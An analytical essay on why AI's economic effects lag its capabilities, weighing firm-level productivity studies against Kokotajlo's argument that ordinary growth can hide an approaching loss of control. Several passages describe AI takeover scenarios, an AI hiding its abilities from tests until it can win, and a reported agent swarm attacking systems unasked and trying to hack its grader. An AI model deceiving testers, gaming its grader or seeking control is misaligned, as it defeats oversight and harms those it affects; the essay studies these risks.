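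Models have also improved greatly since April 2025. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that sceptics now have to explain why AI could not learn a given job, because a company can pay to record people doing a task and train the next model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their case never depended on models not improving. When interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025, they objected in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a single product should not change anyone's view of AI's trajectory. By the same reasoning, a single impressive model does not refute them. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would be better evidence against them, and they list the speed of adoption in their essay as a key measure to track. Ordinary GDP growth is weaker evidence in their favour,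 since Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that growth could stay ordinary until it was too late to act.

Their emphasis has changed in 2026. Their original essay gave little space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves AI, and they expected that automation to increase gradually. In July, Narayanan said the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement breaks it. This exception matters because an AI company that automates its own research does not have to wait for hospitals or insurers to reorganise. But he doubts that recursive self-improvement would quickly transform the rest of the economy. A new medical treatment, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

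Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to be the main bottleneck. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to verify and open-ended work. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Narayanan's July remark that language models seem nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science has held up less well, at least in mathematics, where AI has since proved famous theorems. But a computer can check a proof, so these successes fit the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work.

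### Attackers do not need to reorganise

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI has changed the job market slowly, but not that its dangers will be equally slow to arrive. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) prompted Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay, which summarises his view and concedes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

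In cybersecurity, they think defenders can gain more than attackers. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders made these tools standard and had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. For biological weapons, they point out that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Researchers have begun to measure this obstacle in trials with novices. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials whether or not AI is involved.

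Slow adoption gives society time to deal with the effects of AI's ordinary use, but it can leave defenders further behind those who misuse AI. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now, much as leading shopping sites were in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring them down. A hospital that wants to protect itself with AI has to find money, hire or train staff and update old equipment without interrupting care. An attacker needs only a model and a target, and can keep trying after each failure.

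## The case that slow adoption conceals danger

Economic growth could stay normal until after people had lost control of AI, so anyone who waits for the growth figures to change before worrying may wait too long. This argument began as a reply to forecasters who used growth to describe how quickly AI would become powerful.

### Christiano's growth criterion

Researchers use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by economic output instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

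Even in what Christiano calls a slow takeoff, the economy would grow much faster than it does now. The world economy grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. In a slow takeoff it would double in four years, which takes growth of 19 per cent a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first, and that version would be almost as useful. If he is right, there will be several years of obvious economic boom before any AI system can overpower people.

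Steady progress in AI can still fail his test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains why by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI drives 1 per cent of world output and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output grows by 6, 14 and 42 per cent in the first three years, then by 113 per cent in the fourth. Over the four years before that fourth year, output grows by only 79 per cent, so it doubles in one year before it has doubled over any four-year period. Yet AI's part grows at the same rate throughout. Two years before the start of this example, the same trend would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

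Laws could also keep AI's effects out of GDP figures. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will stop most AI systems from changing fields such as housing and medicine. People could then have very powerful tools without becoming much richer.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", by which he meant the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day could come long before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a system that nobody will later be able to stop. His argument runs as follows:

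1. Growth will accelerate only some time after AI gains the capabilities needed to accelerate it. Other causes, such as fusion power or space mining, are unlikely within twenty years.
2. A point of no return would also come some time after AI gained the capabilities that led to it.
3. The capabilities may differ in the two cases, and so may the delays.
4. The point of no return could therefore come years before growth accelerates, years after, or at about the same time.

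Kokotajlo concludes that growth is a poor guide to danger, and that anyone who expects growth to accelerate at the same time as the point of no return has to explain why. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come first, but does not claim to have shown that it will.

Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2030, but firms need eight years to reorganise around it, so growth takes off in 2038. Suppose also that AI that could seize control arrives in 2034 and needs two years to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2036, before the boom, even though the dangerous capability arrived four years after the useful one. The longer firms take to reorganise, the more likely this order of events becomes. The slow electrification of factories therefore supports Kokotajlo's case as well as the case for calm, unless whatever slows firms down would also slow a takeover.

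He lists nine ways in which the point of no return could come first. Several depend on cost. AI has to be cheaper than people before it can take over ordinary jobs, so a system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for writing claims letters. But a political faction might pay that much for its advice, and the system could end up effectively controlling the faction. Speeding up the world economy also takes time, because it means designing and testing products, building factories and competing with established firms, whereas wars and political takeovers are sometimes over within two years.

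An AI system with harmful aims might not need to fight. If its developers had used a faulty method to make it safe, it would only have to help persuade the people in charge that the method had worked. A company or government that dismissed the risks could do much the same with AI tools that had no aims of their own. In another of his scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI for themselves, so it never reaches the economy. In another, AI-assisted persuasion damages public debate so badly that societies can no longer agree on how to handle AI.

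One objection is that AI should show up in the economy before it becomes dangerous, because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world. Kokotajlo replies that growth would accelerate only once AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent, and by then it could probably cause at least one kind of irreversible loss. The reply is plausible but rests on a guess about which tasks AI will master early. A system could automate 30 per cent of the world's work by handling invoices, translation and customer calls, which would give it little ability to seize power.

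### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. By the estimates he uses, world output was still following the same trend as in antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth did not rise sharply until around 1850. A ruler in 1600 who looked for signs of European dominance in world output would therefore have seen nothing unusual.

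The example is better evidence about the order of events than about their speed, since the conquests took about two centuries. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire in about two years, but he had help from large armies of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, neither of which he owed to superior technology. The ships and guns used to conquer the empires were also different inventions from the steam engines that later raised output. Kokotajlo himself wonders whether the internet corresponds to the ships and AI to the steam engines, in which case AI would bring the growth. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, partly because it is hard to say what in that history corresponds to an AI system that pursues the wrong aims.

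Slow growth also didn't hide the conquests from the people who suffered them, since they could see the ships. The example is therefore a good reason to doubt growth as a warning sign, but it doesn't suggest that other warnings would be missing.

### Definitions that assume the complements

Some forecasters define advanced AI by the effect it would have if adoption were not slow. Kokotajlo quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or about 30 per cent a year, if people "used [it] everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Because the definition doesn't require that people actually use the software this widely, transformative AI could already exist while the world economy was still growing by 3 per cent a year.

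The condition rightly separates what software could do from what firms have done with it, but it makes the definition very hard to check. Nobody can observe how fast the economy would grow if every firm made full use of AI. The condition also doesn't specify how much reorganisation to assume. The insurer in the earlier example would profit from faster drafting immediately, but would profit from redesigned review only after 600 letters. A forecaster who assumes only faster drafting will expect much less growth from the same model than one who also assumes the redesign.

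In a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson says AI could "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to software and working methods, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. AI could readily automate the task if there were also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it now. Davidson measures takeoff from the time AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the time it could readily automate all of them. His median estimate for this period was three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than 20 years.

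Davidson considered measuring takeoff by growth rates, but saw that AI's capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks held back its effect on GDP. He instead starts takeoff at a level of AI capability, which could be reached without anyone noticing. He estimates that AI at that level could do a fifth of the work in a 100-trillion-dollar world economy, half of which goes to labour. That would add about 10 trillion dollars a year to output, but only if firms used AI wherever it was profitable. He concedes that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure. It is also uncertain whether a hospital could change a process within a year until it tries.

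In the report, Davidson noted that valuations of the AI market ranged from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars. He took this as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, since automating 1 per cent would be worth about 500 billion dollars a year. Inferring capability from sales works only if firms already use AI for most of what it could readily do. If the adoption gap is large, the true share could be several times higher.

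Even a perfect measure of which tasks AI could automate would not show when a point of no return will come. Davidson thinks AI able to do all cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity. But his model cannot predict when AI will become unusually good at deception, and it leaves out delays in deployment.

### AI companies as first adopters

AI companies probably have the shortest adoption delay. They own the models and can use them before anyone else. They employ the people who know best how to get good work out of the models, and they can reorganise their own research without waiting for customers. Much of that research is writing and running code, which computers can partly check.

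Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, shows how fast adoption can be. Before February 2025, the company's model, Claude, wrote only a few per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. American factories took about thirty years to make a comparable switch to electric motors. Anthropic also changed the surrounding work, as the insurer had to. People could not review code as fast as Claude could write it, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

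AI's effect on research is smaller than the amount of code implies. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents that take on complex tasks and speed up experiments across the company's research teams.

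People still choose most of the goals. In one Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about 18,000 dollars in computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks AI will most likely keep speeding up its engineering while people stay in control of research.

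Company leaders disagree about how far recursive self-improvement has gone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), discussed in *An Alien Mind* how to pace recursive self-improvement. According to a commentary of the same title by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki expects such self-improvement within a few years.

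Even a huge acceleration in AI research would hardly show in national statistics at first. Suppose 10,000 people do this research in the United States and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. That is like adding 90,000 workers to a workforce of about 160 million, an increase of less than 0.06 per cent. Even if their work is worth ten times the average, the increase is only about half a per cent. Spending on data centres would appear in the growth figures well before the researchers' achievements did.

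Faster AI research could make a loss of control more likely. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that automated researchers could produce more experiments and code than people can check, and that researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Safety research may also speed up less than other research, because its results are harder to measure. But people who spend less time coding could spend more on oversight, and AI systems leave detailed records that human colleagues would not. Chan and colleagues found little data on which of these effects are larger. They also warn that most measurements cover software engineering, and that shortages of computing power could limit how much research speeds up.

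### What would count against the argument

Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with almost any world in which AI has little economic impact. The same growth figures would appear if AI were weak, strong and safe but little used, or close to causing a catastrophe. The argument therefore limits how much reassurance people can take from low impact, but low impact cannot be evidence of danger.

Ordinary economic growth is more reassuring if a boom is likely to come before a loss of control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent estimate that AI will be able to seize control within three years, and thinks that if it will not, there is a 99 per cent chance that growth would look ordinary today. Kokotajlo's argument might suggest a 90 per cent chance of ordinary growth even if AI will be able to seize control, in which case seeing ordinary growth lowers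 the forecast only to 9.2 per cent. If Christiano is right that a boom would usually come first, that chance might be only 30 per cent, and the forecast falls to 3.3 per cent.

AI companies are the best place to look for evidence against this argument, because they have few of the obstacles that hold back hospitals and insurers. If they had reorganised around their models and their research had not sped up, the argument would be considerably weaker, since weak models would be the natural explanation for AI's small impact elsewhere. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the models are not weak, though it shows strength in research and engineering rather than an ability to seize control. It would also count against Kokotajlo if output grew by 15 per cent a year while models still failed well-run tests of dangerous capabilities, since the economic effects would then have come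 before the danger.

Evidence that a takeover also needs complements that are slow to put in place would weaken the case further. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability and power, and even a capable AI system that nobody has connected to weapons, bank accounts or power grids has to gain access to them. People may notice it trying. Kokotajlo's answer was that such a system would only have to win over the authorities, because its opponents were a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. That description of its opponents was fair in 2020, but by September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower progress, and Kahn reports that Pachocki was hoping for it.

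In Amodei's main example of danger, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident supports Kokotajlo's claim that serious warning signs can appear without affecting growth. It also shows that people can still notice such signs, since investigators examined the incident and rival companies changed their plans.

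In one version of the argument, an AI system could hide its abilities from every test and behave well until it was certain to win. If such a system existed, a forecaster should expect good behaviour, poor test results and ordinary growth, so observing low impact cannot count for or against it. The case for taking this possibility seriously has to rest on other evidence, such as experiments in which models deceive their testers or deliberately do badly.

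## What firm studies show about why gains are delayed

When a firm buys an AI system and sees no productivity gain, it may not have made the complementary investments, or it may still be putting resources into the changeover. There may also be a gain that its figures don't capture, or the AI may not be good enough. All four explanations predict flat productivity at first, so researchers have to study what happens inside firms to tell them apart.

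| Explanation | What researchers should find | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Missing complements | Gains on single tasks that stall at steps the firm has not changed | Redesigned work, even with the same model |
| Costly adjustment | A real fall in output or profit after adoption, with signs of disruption | Time, if the firm survives |
| Poor measurement | More finished work, or more hours spent on redesign, than the accounts show | Better accounts |
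| Weak AI | Little gain on single tasks even at well-prepared firms, or work that needs heavy correction | A better model, even with the same organisation |

A firm can have several of these problems at once. For example, an insurer that redesigns its claims process because it lacks complements will probably also face adjustment costs during the redesign.

### American factories before chatbots

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve in factories, using US Census Bureau surveys that asked manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so "AI" here means systems such as cameras that spot faulty parts and software that predicts when a machine will fail. About 23 per cent of plants used AI in 2021.

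Among roughly 28,500 plants in the 2021 survey, those that used more AI produced more, but mainly because they were larger. The difference disappeared once McElheran and colleagues controlled for size and industry. After they also controlled for management, skills, other digital tools, and buildings and machinery, a plant one standard deviation above the average in AI use had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity (TFP) than a plant with average use.

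Well-run plants are probably more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI look better than it is. To deal with this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much AI a plant uses but is otherwise unrelated to its productivity. Their instrument was whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, as about 12 per cent did. Plants whose managers did not name it used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and had about 6 per cent lower labour productivity. If the instrument is related to productivity only through AI use, this small amount of extra AI must have caused the whole difference. Dividing −0.064, the productivity difference in logarithms, by 0.083 gives −0.77, or a 54 per cent loss of labour productivity for a one standard deviation increase in AI use. The same method gives a 44 per cent loss of TFP, with a 95 per cent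 confidence interval from about 13 to 65 per cent.

The division makes the estimate fragile, because it multiplies any other difference in productivity between the two groups of plants by twelve. If plants with enough expertise were 2 per cent less productive for an unrelated reason, that alone would look like a 21 per cent loss from AI. McElheran and colleagues checked for such reasons in two kinds of plant where expertise did not lead to more AI, workshops that make varied goods to order and plants that are their firm's only one. Expertise had no clear relationship with productivity in either, as they had hoped. But both results are too imprecise to rule out the same 6 per cent gap.

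The 44 per cent figure also applies to only about 3 per cent of plants, those that used a lot of AI but would not have done so without their expertise. Compared with the average plant, these plants were more likely to belong to a firm with several plants, but much less likely to be highly digitalised or to share a site with headquarters. They may have had too little good data to train the systems. McElheran and colleagues do not treat the figure as typical.

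McElheran and colleagues provide a better guide to the usual loss. They compared the productivity of about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. Comparing each firm with itself removes any lasting difference between good and bad firms. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2 per cent.

The loss grew with a firm's age. When the estimate allows for age, the effect of one standard deviation more AI on productivity is 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age), which is zero at about 13 years. A five-year-old firm would gain about 3 per cent and a forty-year-old firm would lose about 3 per cent. Firms that were trying to enter new markets also lost less.

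### Lost routines and later growth

Several findings suggest that poor measurement does not explain all of the factories' losses. AI use raised the stock of half-finished goods, a common sign that the steps of a production line no longer work well together. The factories also bought more industrial robots and cut staff. These estimates come from the same fragile instrument, so their direction is more informative than their size.

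Older plants also dropped management routines that had worked, such as having workers review performance figures and making sure that everyone on the floor knew the production targets. At plants more than 25 years old, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced a score for such practices by 0.83 standard deviations. McElheran and colleagues combined this estimate with results from a field experiment in Indian factories that had measured what the practices were worth, and calculated that losing them would cut TFP by 32 per cent. They concluded that this explained roughly half of the older plants' total TFP loss of 68 per cent.

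The lost practices explain a smaller share of the productivity loss, about 35 per cent, when it is measured in logarithms, which account for the way losses compound. A plant that loses 32 per cent of its productivity keeps 68 per cent, and must then lose more than half of that to fall to 32 per cent of its original level. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), from April of that year, gives a similar figure of one-third. By either measure, the finding complicates the usual advice to invest in complements, because these plants already had valuable intangible capital and AI displaced some of it.

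Firms that used AI in 2017 later grew faster. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8 per cent more growth in employment by 2021, 0.5 per cent more in revenue and 0.3 per cent more in labour productivity. The productivity gain is about a sixth of the earlier 2 per cent loss, although the two measures differ, so the average adopter had probably not recovered its losses after four years. The comparison also includes only firms that survived, which leaves out any that failed partly because of AI. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the growth estimates are probably too favourable and that they cannot determine when adoption produces a net gain.

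These results are the best evidence that adopting AI can cause a real dip in productivity, but they may not apply to language models. A manufacturer that installs machine vision has to alter a production line and may lose output while it does so. A law firm can buy chatbot subscriptions without interrupting its work, so its dip is likely to be shallower. But it also has less reason to reorganise, so it may wait longer for a gain.

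### Executives' answers

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms were using AI around the end of 2025, most often to generate text, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone to confirm their identities and do not pay them, which keeps out the impostors common in paid online surveys.

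The question may have been too coarse to detect small gains. It was about AI's effect on sales per employee, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a "small" effect as 2.5 per cent and a "large" one as 7.5 per cent when calculating averages. An executive who suspected a gain of half a per cent might well have answered that there was none. Sales per employee also stay the same if clerks finish their letters earlier but the insurer handles the same number of claims with the same staff. The answers are good evidence that AI had not yet changed most firms' results much, but they are compatible with all four explanations.

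The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the following three years, and by 2.25 per cent in the United States. They expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while American employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent. An average productivity gain of 1.4 per cent would result if 56 per cent of firms expected a small gain and the rest expected none. Executives on the American and British panels have forecast their own sales and employment well, but they have had much less practice at forecasting the effects of AI. They used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

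Executives interviewed later in 2026 blamed their organisations for the delay. Peck quotes a workplace consultant who says individuals report gains but companies see hardly any results. Some firms also hold back because they fear liability, for example if an AI agent uses a bank customer's account to buy something the customer does not want. Clear rules on who pays for such mistakes are also a complement, but a bank cannot create them alone.

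### Code review as a bottleneck

Software companies record nearly every change to their code, so researchers can see where a gain disappears. An engineer writes code and submits it as a "pull request". A colleague reviews it, often asks for changes, and then approves it. The company then merges the code into its product and releases it.

Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) followed these steps at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers track engineering work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. The tools included assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, and agents.

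| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks finished and released | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent in finished work. A flat count would be misleading if engineers had taken on bigger tasks, as they might have, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that tasks had grown. They also found no measurable change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in firms' total staff, but the estimate for engineers was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8 per cent.

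Code review held up the gains from agents. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week and agents raise submissions from 100 to 123. If the code is as good as before, 23 pull requests have to wait. If each review also takes 10 per cent longer, the reviewers finish only 91, and the team releases less than it did without the agents.

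Poor measurement probably does not explain this result, because Chen and Stratton counted finished tasks rather than relying on sales or accounts. Missing complements and weak AI are harder to tell apart. A queue forms if a firm has too few reviewers for sound code, which is a missing complement, or if the code contains more mistakes, which is a weakness of the AI. The extra revisions suggest that mistakes are at least part of the problem, and Chen and Stratton's model includes both causes.

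The study's main weakness is that firms chose when to adopt. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm with quick approvals may also be better run.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in writing code shrink before release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard production formula that gives the two equal weight, doubling the AI's contribution would raise output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited contribution would raise it by only 26 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase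 in total app use, so some of the extra software may have been of little value.

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to relieve these human bottlenecks. If a future model can review code reliably, the review queue could disappear even at firms that never redesigned anything. Economists might then conclude that weak AI had caused the delay, even though hiring more reviewers would also have shortened it.

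### A company that set out to double its output

One software company overcame the review bottleneck by changing how it reviewed code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order.

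The order itself had little direct effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level after three months and twice the earlier level after nine. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

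Code review had to change because the company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The insurer in the earlier example redesigned its review in much the same way, but kept a person reading the flagged passages.

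He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. That measure can miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. However, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers at other companies. Their individual gains persisted to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. The figures do not show that AI caused these increases, and Faros sells engineering analytics, so it benefits when managers worry about such problems.

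The company He and colleagues studied was close to an ideal case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and that spending rose from 42 dollars per developer in July 2025 to 856 dollars in April 2026. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. Depending on the statistical method, the average gain after adoption ranges from about 14 to 42 per cent, and the lower estimates are not clearly different from zero.

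The slow climb may reflect people's need for practice and new routines before they benefit from AI, but better models could also explain it. Anthropic released three during the study, and AI use at the company studied was rising steeply throughout. He and colleagues tested for a jump in output after each release, and found an equally large jump after an invented release date in August 2025. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of better models from that of greater experience. The study also measures output in pull requests, the stage at which Chen and Stratton still found a gain, and does not show whether the company's customers got twice as much useful software.

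### When AI slowed developers down

In early 2025, AI tools did not even speed up coding in some settings. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each task had an equal chance of being assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

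Weak AI is a natural explanation, since the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026. But missing complements may also have contributed, because only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI code editor in the trial, before the trial began. Becker and colleagues also warn that better prompts, scaffolding or additional training might have produced a speed-up with the same models. If so, part of what looked like weak AI was a failure to draw out what the models could do.

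METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished 4 per cent faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which may have discouraged others from taking part.

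The result for the ten returning developers is a hint that the earlier slowdown was temporary. It does not show why the slowdown ended, because these developers had both better tools and more practice.

The first trial also showed how badly people can judge their own gains. After finishing, the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that workers thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Some of the gains that workers report but that don't appear in their companies' results may therefore never have existed. This is less of a problem for Chen and Stratton or for He and colleagues, who measured output from records rather than self-reports.

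### Intangible capital or better firms?

If missing complements cause the delay, firms that already have them should adopt AI sooner and gain more from it. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies that had spent more on selling and administration were more likely to buy ChatGPT's business version, which supports the prediction about adoption. The buyers were also larger and more valuable than other US public companies, and spent more on research.

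The finding is about which firms buy AI, so it doesn't show which firms benefit from it. As with the earlier studies of computers, well-run firms may simply do all of these things. The comparison group also includes companies that use AI from OpenAI's competitors, which probably makes the measured differences too small. Use kept growing after purchase. Firms that had adopted by June 2025 generated about four times as many output tokens in March 2026. They may have been learning to use the product, but new features and longer answers would also raise the count.

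Evidence on the second part of the prediction comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025), which studied listed companies in China from 2016 to 2022. The study used patents to measure each technology field's readiness, meaning how far the field had already been combined with AI. Companies with strong AI capabilities gained more in productivity and innovation if they worked in fields with high readiness. Most of the extra gain came from progress in the fields themselves, not from companies moving into more promising ones.

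Drug discovery is one of their examples. Early attempts to use AI often disappointed because biological data were scattered or inaccessible and simulation models were underdeveloped. Companies did better once large databases and better methods existed. A drug company could not have solved this by reorganising its own laboratories, so readiness is a complement outside the firm. Readiness also partly measures how good AI is at the work, which makes low readiness hard to distinguish from weak AI.

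Firms that use AI may have been better to begin with, and Zeng and colleagues tried to account for this by using local government policies promoting AI as the instrumental variable. But governments may introduce such policies where industries are already growing, or alongside other help for business. The factory evidence is another reason not to assume that intangible capital is always beneficial. Older plants generally have more accumulated know-how, and they lost the most, probably because much of that know-how suited their earlier ways of working.

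### Separating complements from better models

A decisive experiment would give several hundred firms the same AI model, keep the model unchanged for five or ten years, and pay a randomly chosen half of the firms to reorganise. If only the reorganised firms gained, missing complements would explain the delay. If neither group gained, the model would probably be too weak. The researchers would also have to record the hours spent on redesign, so that they did not mistake time spent adjusting for a failure to gain.

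No study comes close to this ideal experiment. McElheran and colleagues followed firms for years, but the firms chose their own AI systems and could replace them. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned AI for individual tasks, so their trial could not show what happens when a whole project reorganises. The agents Chen and Stratton studied improved during the study. A firm would also have little reason to join the ideal experiment, since it would have to work with an outdated model while its competitors switched to newer ones.

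A smaller version would be practical. A company with many similar offices could introduce a new model in some, a redesigned process in others, and both in a third group, while the rest changed nothing. In the earlier insurance example, redesigning review and approval saved far more time per letter than a better drafting model would. A trial lasting a few months would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the redesign, though it would miss complements that take years to build.

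The closest existing comparison comes from the company that doubled its output. In any given month, its developers had access to the same AI tools for all of its code. Adopting AI raised output by an estimated 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. The gain therefore depended heavily on where developers used the tools. However, developers were not randomly assigned to old or new code, and the newer collections also used more modern programming technology. The company could try to close the gap by tidying its old code, which would be a complementary investment, or wait for a model that works well on untidy code.

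## How much capability evaluators miss

Slow adoption by firms does not hide a model's abilities from the people who test it. An evaluator can give a model a hacking exercise on the day of its release, and the result does not depend on whether any insurer has redesigned its claims process to use AI. The argument that slow adoption conceals danger therefore applies much less to people who run dangerous-capability evaluations than to people who judge AI by its economic effects.

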